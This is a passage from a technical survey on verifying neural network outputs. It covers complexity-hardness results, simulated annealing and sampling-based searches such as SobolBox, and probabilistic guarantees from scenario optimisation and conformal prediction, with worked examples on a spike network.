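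which is positive exactly when at least one of the three conditions holds. The final output w is minus the smallest of these clause values. With inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum of w is −1 or lower if the formula has a solution, and 0 if it does not. A fast method for output ranges would therefore solve 3-SAT. (Ruan and colleagues state the condition as w being unable to reach 0, but w is always 0 when every input is 0. The condition should be that w can go below 0.)

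When a network has few inputs, most of the 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states never occur. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse a method that lists only those that do. Like the exact star-set tools described earlier, it cuts the input region wherever a neuron switches on or off, then solves one linear program for each final region. For ℓ layers, counting the output layer, with at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the running time is

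n^((ℓ − 1)d) × a polynomial in N,

where N is the number of bits needed to write down the network. For a single hidden layer, the largest possible number of regions is:

| Free inputs | 100 hidden neurons | 1,000 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| 5 | 79 million | 8.3 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3,072 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

With few inputs, the number of regions grows much like the number of queries, but with the neuron count in place of K/2ε. With many inputs, the number of regions stops growing at 2ⁿ, while the worst-case number of queries has no such limit. Branch and bound usually examines far fewer cases than the maximum in the table. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how long a verifier will take on a typical trained network.

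### How network size affects DeepGO

For a given K, as the previous section noted, the number of queries DeepGO makes does not depend on the size of the network. Ruan and colleagues go further and say that its complexity depends on the number of inputs that change instead of the number of hidden neurons. But K can grow exponentially with depth. Consider a layer that computes

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2),

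which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying t twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks and the slope. After 30 applications, the network has only 60 hidden neurons and one input, but K is about a billion. A uniform grid with ε = 0.1 would need over 5 billion queries.

Froese and colleagues proved more generally that, if the number of layers is unlimited, it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with a single input ever gives a positive output. Their network treats the input as a whole number and extracts its digits one layer at a time. Each digit selects a variable to set to true, and the remaining layers check whether the selection satisfies a formula. With 100 variables and ten digits, the input can encode any of 10²⁰ selections.

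A search whose number of queries did not depend on network size would solve these one-input problems in polynomial time and prove that P = NP. DeepGO is not such a search, because K would be enormous for these networks. Ruan and colleagues also argue that their problem is in NP by counting one search per input, but the searches are nested, so the numbers of queries multiply.

A small K may also be hard to calculate. Froese and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest valid K within any fixed factor. Adding a ReLU to the output of a network with one hidden layer shows why. If the original output is never positive, the new output is always zero and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An approximation within a fixed factor would distinguish 0 from a positive constant, and so would show whether the original output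 is ever positive.

Restricting the architecture makes some of these problems easier. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is a convex function and we can find its minimum in polynomial time. But *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing the exact Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is still hard for these networks, even with one hidden layer.

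### Hardness with few inputs

Many practical questions have few free inputs, such as the five in ACAS Xu. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, listing the regions takes polynomial time, but the exponent increases with d. A better kind of running time would be

f(d) × Nᶜ,

where f can be any function and the exponent c is the same for every d. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. If c were 2, doubling the size of the network would multiply the time by 4 for any d. With a running time of Nᵈ, it would multiply the time by 32 for five inputs and by 256 for eight.

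Froese and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this kind is unlikely to exist. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output is W[1]-hard in the input dimension. W[1] is a class of problems that theorists believe are not all FPT, and its role is similar to that of NP in ordinary complexity theory. With ℓ layers, the problem is W[ℓ − 1]-hard, a higher level in a series of increasingly large classes. The same hardness results hold for approximating the maximum output within any fixed factor.

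The proof for one hidden layer uses spikes like the one in g. It starts from a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, in which every point has one of k colours. The problem is to find k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, and each point corresponds to a whole number. The output is the sum of two kinds of term:

- For each colour, a function of that input has a spike of height 1 at the number of every point with that colour.
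- For each pair of colours, a function of the two inputs has a ridge of height 1 wherever their sum matches a line between two points. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs of points have the same sum.

With three colours there are three terms of each kind, so the output reaches 6 if the graph contains a suitable triangle. Otherwise, at every input at least one term is zero, so the maximum is at most 5. Each spike or ridge takes three neurons, as in g. The weights show where every spike and ridge is, but it is still hard to determine whether they all meet at one input.

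### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the regions is essentially optimal. They showed that for a fixed number of layers, no algorithm can run in f(d) × N^(o(d)) time, where the exponent o(d) grows more slowly than d. Das and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Lipschitz constants. Both results depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0.

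ETH turned out to be false in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, an algorithm from the AI company OpenAI solves 3-SAT in about

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

time, which grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The refutation affects the results in this section as follows:

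| Result | Assumption needed | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds on queries | None about computation | Unchanged |
| Running time of listing the regions | None | Unchanged |
| NP-hardness, including with one input | P ≠ NP, to rule out polynomial time | Unchanged |
| W-hardness in the input dimension | FPT ≠ W[1], to rule out f(d) × Nᶜ | Still proved, but the assumption has lost some support |
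| Listing the regions is essentially optimal | ETH | No longer established |

ETH implied that FPT and W[1] are different, so theorists have lost one argument for that assumption. The two classes could still be different, but that would not be enough to restore the last result. Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, notes that assuming FPT ≠ W[1] seems too weak to distinguish between running times such as n^(√k) and nᵏ. A verifier whose running time grows as n^(√d) is therefore no longer ruled out. For 100 neurons and nine inputs, that would reduce the main factor from 10¹⁸ to 10⁶.

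The refutation does not provide such a verifier. Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false. The new algorithm gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a question about a network would probably add too many as well, since the formula would have to represent all the arithmetic with the weights.

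Even for 3-SAT, the speed-up has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that a computer could store.

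## Simulated annealing and other searches that assume only continuity

Without the weights or a valid Lipschitz constant, a search can give only an inner estimate of the output range. Because the network is continuous, inputs close enough to the one with the highest output give nearly the same output. A search that keeps sampling every part of the input box will therefore eventually come as close to the maximum as we like, but we cannot tell from the samples when it has done so.

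### Uniform random queries

The simplest such search draws each input uniformly at random and keeps the highest and lowest outputs. On the spike network g, the base of the spike is 0.002 wide in an interval of length 2, so each query lands on it with probability 0.001. A thousand queries all miss with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

A query can land on the spike without returning a value above 1. Near the edges of the spike's base, g is only slightly above 0.5, lower than the values of almost 1 near the ends of the interval. To show that g exceeds 1, a query must land on the upper part of the spike, and to come within 0.1 of the maximum, it must land in a region only 0.0001 wide.

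| Uniform queries | Chance of touching the spike | Chance of an output above 1 | Chance of an output above 2.401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 53% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 39% |

If every query has a probability of at least p of landing in a target region, the probability that n queries all miss it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, for any positive p. But choosing n in advance requires knowing p, which depends on how wide the peak is.

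### How simulated annealing works

Simulated annealing makes most of its queries near the current input, but sometimes moves to a worse one so that it can escape a local extreme. Rojas and colleagues use it to find the minimum of a network F over a box. (To find the maximum, we can run the same search on −F.) It starts from a random input x and a high "temperature" T, then proceeds as follows:

1. Propose a new input y by adding normally distributed random noise to x.
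2. If y is outside the box, reflect it back inside.
3. Run the network on y and calculate Δ = F(y) − F(x).
4. Move to y if Δ is negative. Otherwise, move there with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. If the current output is the lowest so far, record it.
6. After N proposals, lower T and repeat, stopping when T falls below a chosen limit.

In a search for the maximum of g, moving from x = 1 to x = 0.6 lowers the output by 0.4. The search accepts this move with probability 0.67 when T is 1, 0.018 when T is 0.1, and practically 0 when T is 0.01.

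The reflection in step 2 works like a mirror at each wall. With a box from −1 to 1, a proposal of 1.3 becomes 0.7. Moving an outside proposal to the nearest wall would also keep it in the box, but proposals would then pile up on the boundary. With reflection, the probability of proposing b from a is the same as that of proposing a from b. Because of this symmetry, a long run at a fixed temperature settles into a simple equilibrium, in which the probability density at x is proportional to

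exp(−(F(x) − F_min)/T),

where F_min is the minimum.

At low temperatures this equilibrium strongly favours the extreme. In a search for the maximum of g at T = 0.1, the spike takes up a thousandth of the interval but has over 99.9% of the equilibrium probability. But the search can't settle there until it proposes a point on the spike, and the chance that a given proposal lands there depends on the size of the proposed steps, not directly on the temperature. From x = 1, steps with a standard deviation of 0.5 land on the spike about once in 500 proposals, and steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 land on it about once in 16 million.

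### Why the outputs converge

Rojas and colleagues state that F(Xᵢ), the output at the search's i-th position, converges in probability to the minimum. For any tolerance, the chance that F(Xᵢ) exceeds the minimum by more than that tolerance tends to zero as i grows. This is true if the width of the proposals stays fixed, but more because of random sampling than because of gradual cooling.

A normal proposal can reach any part of the box in one step from any input in the box. Its density there therefore has a positive lower limit, so each proposal has at least a fixed probability p of landing near the minimum. The bound (1 − p)ⁿ from uniform sampling also applies. Since step 5 keeps the best output found, this output converges to the minimum under any cooling schedule, including a constant temperature.

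Cooling matters only for the current position, which could otherwise keep leaving the minimum after finding it. Bélisle (1992), in *Convergence theorems for a class of simulated annealing algorithms on ℝd*, proved convergence in probability when the proposal density has a positive lower limit, and even allowed the cooling to adapt during the search. Gerber and Bornn (2015), in *Convergence Results for a Class of Time-Varying Simulated Annealing Algorithms*, proved the stronger result that the outputs converge with probability 1 if

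Σ Tₙ log n

is finite, where Tₙ is the temperature at proposal n. To accept a worse output, the search draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and checks that it is at most exp(−Δ/Tₙ), which limits Δ to Tₙ log(1/U). With probability 1, U falls below 1/n² only finitely often. From some point on, each accepted increase is therefore at most 2Tₙ log n, and the increases have a finite total. The output has to settle somewhere, and because proposals keep landing near the minimum, it can only settle there.

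Geometric cooling, in which Tᵢ = T₀δⁱ for some δ between 0 and 1, easily meets this condition. Classical theory requires much slower cooling because it covers searches that may have to pass through worse states to reach a better one. Bruce Hajek's 1988 analysis, which Rojas and colleagues cite, shows that if the temperature after t steps is c/log(1 + t), such a search on a finite set converges only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. When proposals can reach the whole box, that depth is in effect zero, because the search can jump straight to a better point and never has to climb out of a local minimum.

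The classical schedule would be of little practical use anyway. A search for the maximum of g that could take only tiny steps would have to pass through x = 0 to get from x = −1 to the spike. The output at x = 0 is 1 lower than at x = −1, so c would have to be at least 1. With c = 1, the temperature would reach 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.01 after about 3 × 10⁴³.

### A stronger claim that fails

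Rojas and colleagues derive this result from a much stronger claim, stated as a theorem, that under geometric cooling the total variation distance between the search's distribution and the equilibrium for the current temperature tends to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. To keep it small, the search's distribution would have to match the equilibrium on every scale, however narrow the equilibrium becomes.

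For this they rely on *Simulated annealing process in general state space* (Haario and Saksman, 1991). A companion paper, *Weak Convergence of the Simulated Annealing Process in General State Space* (Haario and Saksman, 1992), gives concrete conditions for this kind of convergence when the set of minima has zero volume. These again include a logarithmic rule that the temperature may fall, roughly, no faster than a constant divided by log i. Geometric cooling breaks this rule. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so breaking the rule does not by itself refute the theorem, but the minimum of g provides a counterexample.

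Near x = 0, g equals the absolute value of x, so at a low temperature T the equilibrium has about 95% of its probability within 3T of zero. Suppose T₀ is 1, δ is 0.9, and the search makes one proposal per temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 steps, T is about 0.000027, so the region within 3T of zero is 0.00016 wide. Each proposal lands there with probability at most 0.00013, so the chance that any of the 100 proposals has done so is at most about 0.013. Since the equilibrium probability of this region is about 0.95, the total variation distance between the search's distribution and the equilibrium is at least 0.93.

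Further steps make this worse. Each step shrinks the region by a tenth but adds only one proposal, so the distance tends to 1 instead of 0. Making more proposals at each temperature only delays the effect. The same argument applies to any isolated minimum at which the equilibrium narrows geometrically. It doesn't apply if the minimum is a flat region, as can happen when a network ends in a ReLU, because the equilibrium then stops narrowing.

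The weaker result about outputs holds despite this failure. An input 0.001 from zero gives an output of 0.001, which is close to the minimum even if the equilibrium is much narrower than 0.001.

### What a finite run can miss

The algorithm as printed cools faster than the theorem assumes. Its update is Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁δⁱ, which multiplies by a higher power of δ each time and gives

Tᵢ = T₀δ^(i(i + 1)/2).

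With δ = 0.99, geometric cooling from 1 to 0.01 takes 459 temperature levels, while the printed rule takes 30. Under the printed rule, the sum in Gerber and Bornn's condition is still finite, so the limit theorem holds, but the search makes about a fifteenth as many proposals before it stops. The printed rule may be a misprint.

Narrowing the proposals is riskier because the limit theorem may no longer apply. Rojas and colleagues advise tuning proposal size to keep the acceptance rate moderate. Near a sharp minimum, this means smaller steps as the temperature falls. Gerber and Bornn note that the standard annealing functions in Matlab and R also shrink their steps in proportion to the temperature. With shrinking steps, the convergence argument holds only if the minimum densities of successive proposals sum to infinity.

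A search may not converge if it uses normal proposals that shrink geometrically. Suppose a search for the maximum of g stays at x = 1 while the standard deviation starts at 0.5 and falls by 10% after each proposal. The chance of ever proposing a point on the spike is only about 1.3%. Cauchy distributions make long jumps more often, and Gerber and Bornn show that they preserve convergence if the width falls no faster than n^(−1/d), where d is the input dimension. Even with a fixed width, small steps explore the box slowly. Haario and Saksman found that the number of proposals needed to spread out over the box grows as the inverse square of the width, so halving the width quadruples the number.

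Rojas and colleagues give no rate of convergence for finite runs. They correctly explain that a rate would depend on features of F that a black-box search can neither observe nor reliably estimate. *Simulated Annealing*, a paper on continuous domains, however, derives versions that reach a specified tolerance with any desired confidence after a known number of steps. But no finite search can bound the maximum of every continuous function, so a guarantee for all such functions has to leave out a small share of the inputs.

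### Tests on fitted functions

To test the algorithm, Rojas and colleagues chose three functions with known minima, drew noisy samples from them, and trained residual networks on the samples. They then searched for the minimum of each network.

| Function | Inputs | Range of each input | Minimum of the function | Network's mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 2 | −4 to 4 | 0 | 1.007 |
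| Drop-Wave | 2 | −5.12 to 5.12 | −1 | 0.022 |
| (x² − 1)² + (y² − 1)² + (z² − 1)² | 3 | −3 to 3 | 0 | 1.416 |

They report that the search converged towards the known minimum each time. But that is the minimum of the original function, and the search ran on a network that only approximates it. With an average error of about 1, the Ackley network could have a minimum well away from 0, in which case an output of 0 would be the wrong answer. (The researchers measured this error from −5 to 5, so part of it may come from outside the search box.)

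The Drop-Wave network fits much better, but the original function still doesn't reliably show where the network's lowest point is. The function's lowest point is surrounded by a ring of local minima that are only 0.064 higher. The network's root-mean-square error is about 0.032, so the network's lowest point could conceivably be on the ring.

The networks would have been easy to check directly, since a grid with a spacing of 0.05 over the Ackley box has only 25,921 points at which to run the network. Such a check would also have shown whether annealing did better than plain sampling. The paper compares annealing inside the box only with annealing that can leave it. On the Ackley network, the unbounded version reached an output of 131.21, although the Ackley function never exceeds 22.4. The network was extrapolating far beyond its training data, so the comparison shows why a search needs boundaries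 but doesn't show how well it finds extremes inside them.

### Sampling first and refining afterwards

Another approach spreads queries over the whole box and then runs a local search from the best ones. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes a black-box tool of this kind, and Das later entered SobolBox in the verification competition.

BoxRL-NNV begins with a Latin hypercube sample, which divides the range of each input into as many equal slices as there are points and places exactly one point in each slice. This covers each input's range more evenly than independent random draws. The tool uses 20 points per input, or 100 in total for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. From the most promising points, it runs L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser that follows slopes while keeping each input within its limits. It takes the smallest and largest outputs found as estimated output bounds, then uses Z3, a solver for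 logical and arithmetic constraints, to check whether any outputs within those bounds could violate the property.

If no violation fits within the estimated bounds, the tool returns "holds". Otherwise it tests the sampled inputs one by one, and returns "violated" if one of them is a counterexample and "unknown" if none is. As printed, the algorithm tests only the original sample at this stage, so if only the local search found a counterexample, the tool would still return "unknown".

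On g, BoxRL-NNV would draw 20 points, one from each slice of width 0.1. The spike fills 2% of the slice from 0.5 to 0.6, so the sample would miss it 98% of the time. The highest sampled output would then come from near one end of the interval, and refining it would give 1. The tool would therefore wrongly return "holds" for the property that g stays below 2.

Das used the tool to check ten properties on each of five ACAS Xu networks. Of the 50 results, 20 were "holds", 15 were "violated" and 15 were "unknown". The checks took 319 seconds in total without a graphics processor. The 20 "holds" results depend on estimated bounds, and Das does not compare them with those of a sound verifier.

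SobolBox replaces the Latin hypercube with a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points designed to fill a box evenly. In one dimension, the first 1,024 points of the standard sequence are evenly spaced. On g they are slightly less than 0.002 apart, so one must land on the spike, whereas 1,024 random points would miss it about 36% of the time. But that point, x ≈ 0.50195, is near the foot of the spike, where g is only 0.596, so a search that refines only the highest outputs would skip it and go to the ends of the interval. With 2,048 points, one lands at x ≈ 0.50098, where g is 2.454, and refining it leads to the tip.

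Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 version, which used L-BFGS-B for this refinement and had an optional mode that fitted a probability distribution to explore complicated regions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version first checks the Sobol points for counterexamples. If it finds none, it adds a particle swarm, in which many points move through the box, each drawn towards its own best result and the group's best. It then runs L-BFGS-B and uses a method called Sign-OPT to look for counterexamples near the extremes it finds.

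SobolBox assumes that violations are most likely near the extremes of the outputs. This always holds for a limit on a single output, because the property fails exactly when the maximum is too high or the minimum too low. The assumption is less reliable for properties that compare outputs, because a dog score can overtake a cat score at an input where neither is at its highest or lowest. Searching for the smallest margin between the two scores would target the violation directly.

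For networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a separate discrete search and never reports that a property holds because, its developer says, a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere. SobolBox's ordinary mode does report that properties hold, although the same reasoning applies to it.

### Adding gradients

A method that gives up layer rules can usually still use gradients. Rojas and colleagues trained their test networks with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, so they could have used gradients in the search as well.

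How much a gradient helps depends on where the search starts and how large its steps are. On g, a climb from any x between 0 and 0.502 reaches the tip of the spike if the steps are small enough. A random start therefore succeeds about one time in four, and at least one of ten random starts succeeds about 94% of the time. With steps of 0.001, ten climbs would take about 3,750 queries, more than uniform sampling needs for the same chance of touching the spike. Larger steps would need fewer queries but could jump over the spike.

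Bouchet and Vidal combine gradients with direct search, a family of methods that compares outputs at chosen points without using slopes. Their goal is to maximise a score calculated from a network's outputs, subject to constraints. Each round has up to four steps:

1. **Attack:** use the gradient to choose a direction for every input and move them all by the same amount.
2. **Covering:** query the point furthest from all earlier queries, within a fixed distance of the best input so far.
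3. **Search:** query any finite set of extra points, chosen by whatever rule the user likes.
4. **Poll:** query points a short distance away in a set of directions that covers the whole space.

If the attack raises the score by at least 0.1%, the method skips the other steps and starts the next round. Otherwise it tries them in order until one succeeds. The attack and the poll each have their own step size, which doubles after a success and halves after a failure.

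The attack alone is not guaranteed to improve the score. Bouchet and Vidal prove that a successful attack gives a direction in which the score increases if the radius is small enough and the attack minimises a suitable measure of error, but the attack software in their experiments uses an unsuitable measure. The convergence guarantee comes from the covering step, which eventually fills the neighbourhood of the best input with queries. This guarantee requires only that the network be continuous and that the constraints define a suitable region, and it is for a local rather than a global maximum.

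With a covering distance of 1, the result on g could depend on the starting point. Around x = 1, the covering step would explore everything from 0 to 1 and find the upper part of the spike within roughly 1,000 queries. Around x = −1, it would explore only from −1 to 0, where no output is higher than its current one, so the method could stay there forever without violating its guarantee. A covering distance of 2 would reach the whole interval from any starting point, so the method would converge to the global maximum through the same dense sampling that makes annealing converge.

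The experiments compared the hybrid with its two parts, the attack and direct search, and with a random line search. The first experiment used ResNet18, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The inputs were 100 weights for blending 100 images, and the task was to find weights that made the classifier's output match its output for the first image alone. The attack alone stopped early at a poor solution. The random line search ran for 1,000 rounds but seldom improved its result. Direct search came close to the best solution after many queries, and the hybrid needed significantly fewer.

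The other two tasks were to explain a decision based on a network that generates game maps, and to maximise biodiesel production in a network that models a chemical reaction. The hybrid did better than the other methods on all three tasks. The attack produced most of its gains early and failed more often near the solution, where direct search took over. A stronger attack that takes several gradient steps gave similar results but ran more slowly. Bouchet and Vidal suggest that when the architecture is visible, combining the attack with an algorithm that exploits the architecture may work better than combining it with direct search.

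## Statements of probability from sampled inputs

Random queries can show that a continuous function rarely exceeds a limit, but no finite set of queries can prove that an arbitrary one never does. "Rarely" is defined relative to a chosen probability distribution over the inputs, such as the uniform distribution on the input box, and the guarantee covers inputs drawn from that distribution. It requires no weights, gradients or Lipschitz constant, and the number of samples does not grow with the input dimension, unlike the worst-case query counts.

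### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a share p or more of the distribution violates the property. As with the uniform queries in the previous section, n independent samples then all miss the violations with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. We choose n so that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ.

If none of the n samples violates the property, we can state with confidence 1 − δ that the violating share is below p. For p = 0.001 and 99% confidence, this requires n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9, so at least 4,603 samples.

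| Violating share is below | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001% | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 | 13,815,504 |

The required number of samples n is roughly ln(1/δ)/p, so raising the confidence takes few extra samples, while ruling out rarer violations takes many. The confidence describes the test procedure, in the sense that if the share of violating inputs were p or more, at most a fraction δ of repeated tests would find no violation. The samples must be drawn independently from the chosen distribution. The points visited by a simulated annealing search don't meet this requirement, because each proposal depends on the previous position.

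Suppose we test whether the spike network g ever exceeds 1 by sampling x uniformly between −1 and 1. The network exceeds 1 on 0.075% of this range, so 4,603 samples all miss the violations about 3% of the time. We would then report that the violating share is below 0.1%, which is true, although g reaches 2.501. The bound limits how often g exceeds 1, but not by how much. The violating share also depends heavily on the input distribution, and is 75% if x is uniform between 0.5 and 0.502.

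When a network has many inputs, a region can be wide in every dimension and still have a tiny probability. Suppose a property fails in one corner of the input box, on a smaller box half as wide in every dimension. With 20 inputs, a uniform sample has about a one in a million chance of landing in the smaller box. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, the chance is about 10⁻⁹²⁵.

Typical outputs can also be far from the extremes. Consider a single neuron that adds up 3,072 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its output can range from −3,072 to 3,072, and someone looking for the worst input could reach the maximum by setting every input to 1. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, the sum has a standard deviation of 32, and about 99.9% of sums lie between −105 and 105. An interval that contains 99.9% of the sampled outputs could therefore cover less than 4% of the output range.

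### Scenario optimisation

The zero-failure bound needs a limit fixed in advance, whereas scenario optimisation computes the limit from the samples. We solve an optimisation problem with one constraint per sample, then bound the probability that the solution violates the constraint given by a new sample. For the upper end of an output range, we find the smallest U such that F(xᵢ) ≤ U for every sample xᵢ, which is the largest sampled output.

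After 4,603 random samples, we can say with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs give a higher output than the largest one found. Let q be the level that the output exceeds for a share p of inputs. The largest of n sampled outputs is below q only if all n are, which happens with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This is just under 1% for p = 0.001 and n = 4,603. The inner estimates from a random search therefore have a probabilistic meaning, but they are still not outer bounds.

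A general formula covers problems with several variables. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, state it for a suitable class of convex problems with d variables, after discarding r extreme samples in a prescribed way. The confidence is at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r + d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. With d = 1 and r = 0, this is the zero-failure bound. Choosing both ends of the output range means d = 2, so the same guarantee for the whole interval takes 6,636 samples instead of 4,603.

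The SAVER toolbox (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses scenario optimisation to expand or shrink a set of allowed outputs until it contains new outputs with a chosen probability. It also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error of an estimated probability distribution at every value at once.

In one experiment, a small network with four inputs and two outputs received inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. The question was whether the outputs stay within a distance of 20,000 from zero with probability 99.9%. Both methods confirmed this with 99.9% confidence, then shrank the set:

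| Method | Samples | Radius after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario optimisation | 12,510 | 16,221 |
| DKW inequality | 3,800,452 | 767 |

The scenario radius depends on the single most extreme sample, while the DKW method ignores the most extreme 0.1% of its samples. But the DKW method allows an error of 0.001 in the estimated probabilities, so its smaller set is guaranteed to contain only 99.8% of outputs. The scenario sample size of 12,510 comes from a general formula and is larger than necessary here. The zero-failure bound requires only 6,905 samples, and with 12,510 the toolbox could have discarded the two largest distances and used the third largest.

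### Conformal prediction and output sets

Conformal prediction gives the same kind of guarantee by ranking samples. Each of m calibration samples gets a score, such as the distance between its output and a predicted value. The method takes the ℓ-th smallest score as a threshold and predicts that a new score will not exceed it. For verification, the 2024 survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* uses the signed distance from the allowed output set as the score, so a negative threshold means that the property holds with the stated probability.

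O'Sullivan and colleagues show that choosing this threshold is a scenario problem with one variable and m − ℓ discarded samples, so the formula above gives the confidence. Conformal prediction is often stated with a weaker guarantee that averages over all possible calibration sets. On average, a new score exceeds the largest of 999 earlier ones with probability at most 0.1%. But for one particular set of 999 samples, the confidence that this probability is below 0.1% is only 63%.

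The simplest output set is a box around the sampled outputs, which can be very loose when a network has many outputs. NNV uses a tighter construction from *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*:

1. Sample inputs, run the network on them, and train a small ReLU network to imitate it.
2. Use layer rules to compute an outer bound for the small network.
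3. Run both networks on new calibration samples and use conformal prediction to bound the difference between their outputs.
4. Enlarge the outer bound by that difference.

The layer rules apply only to the imitation, so the original network can have any architecture. Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on TinyYOLO, an object detector, using three properties chosen at random from 72. They used 9,230 calibration samples per property, exactly the number required for 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence when the threshold is the second-largest score. All three properties held at that coverage and confidence, and each check took between 111 and 132 seconds. Tumlin and colleagues state that the output set may omit the outputs of some inputs. NNV labels both these results and sound proofs "UNSAT", so a user has to check which mode produced a verdict.

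The small network becomes hard to train and analyse when many pixels can vary. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) replace it with a "clipping block". They collect outputs from a set of training samples and form their convex hull, the smallest convex region containing them. For each calibration sample, a linear program finds the closest point in the hull, and conformal prediction bounds the remaining distance. Enlarging the hull by this bound gives the output set. The method first compresses the outputs to the few directions in which they vary most, to keep the linear programs manageable.

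They applied these methods to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel in an image:

| Images | Parameters | Output values | Calibration samples | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
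| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The first three rows use the clipping block and the last uses a simple box. The reported confidence was 99.7% in every case. Exact methods are far from being able to handle these networks, whereas the running time of this analysis depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. But the robustness guarantee covers image changes drawn from a chosen distribution, not changes chosen by an attacker. The effects of these two kinds of change can differ greatly when many pixels vary, as in the example of the sum of 3,072 inputs.

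### Probability boxes

Often only part of the uncertainty about an input is random. For example, a sensor's readings might have a known distribution, plus an error whose maximum size is all we know. A probability box, or p-box, represents both kinds of uncertainty. For every value x, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the input is at most x. The p-box includes every distribution that stays within these limits.

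Suppose the input to g is x = u + e, where u is uniform between −0.8 and 0.8 and e is an unknown error between −0.1 and 0.1. We can cut the range of u into eight equal slices, each with probability 1/8, and widen each slice by 0.1 at both ends to allow for the error. Only two of the widened slices contain part of the spike, so the probability that g exceeds 1 is at most 25%. With finer slices, this upper limit approaches 12.6%, which is the probability if the error always takes the value that makes g largest. Without any error, the probability would be 0.09%.

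A p-box can be carried through a network by applying layer rules to each slice, but the looseness of those rules then affects the probabilities. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) instead cover the input p-box with sample points, run the network on them, and prove error bounds for ReLU networks when the covering is dense enough. On ACAS Xu, they used the method both for verification and to estimate how loose the earlier layer-rule approach was. The density required depends on how steeply the network can change, which cannot be determined from outputs alone.

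With full access to the weights, a verifier can prove a probability without sampling error. For uniform inputs, it can use layer rules and splitting to show that g is at most 1 everywhere outside the interval from 0.5 to 0.502, so the violating share is at most 0.1% with certainty. Further splitting reduces this to the exact value of 0.075%. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies this idea with linear relaxations. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which helps them decide where to split. The final range for the safe probability is still guaranteed.

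### Extrapolating to the worst case

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a grey-box method that uses samples to estimate how far an input can move before its class changes. As with the local Lipschitz constants described earlier, if the input's class leads a rival class by m, and the slope of that lead is at most L within a distance R of the input, then min(m/L, R) is a safe distance for that rival.

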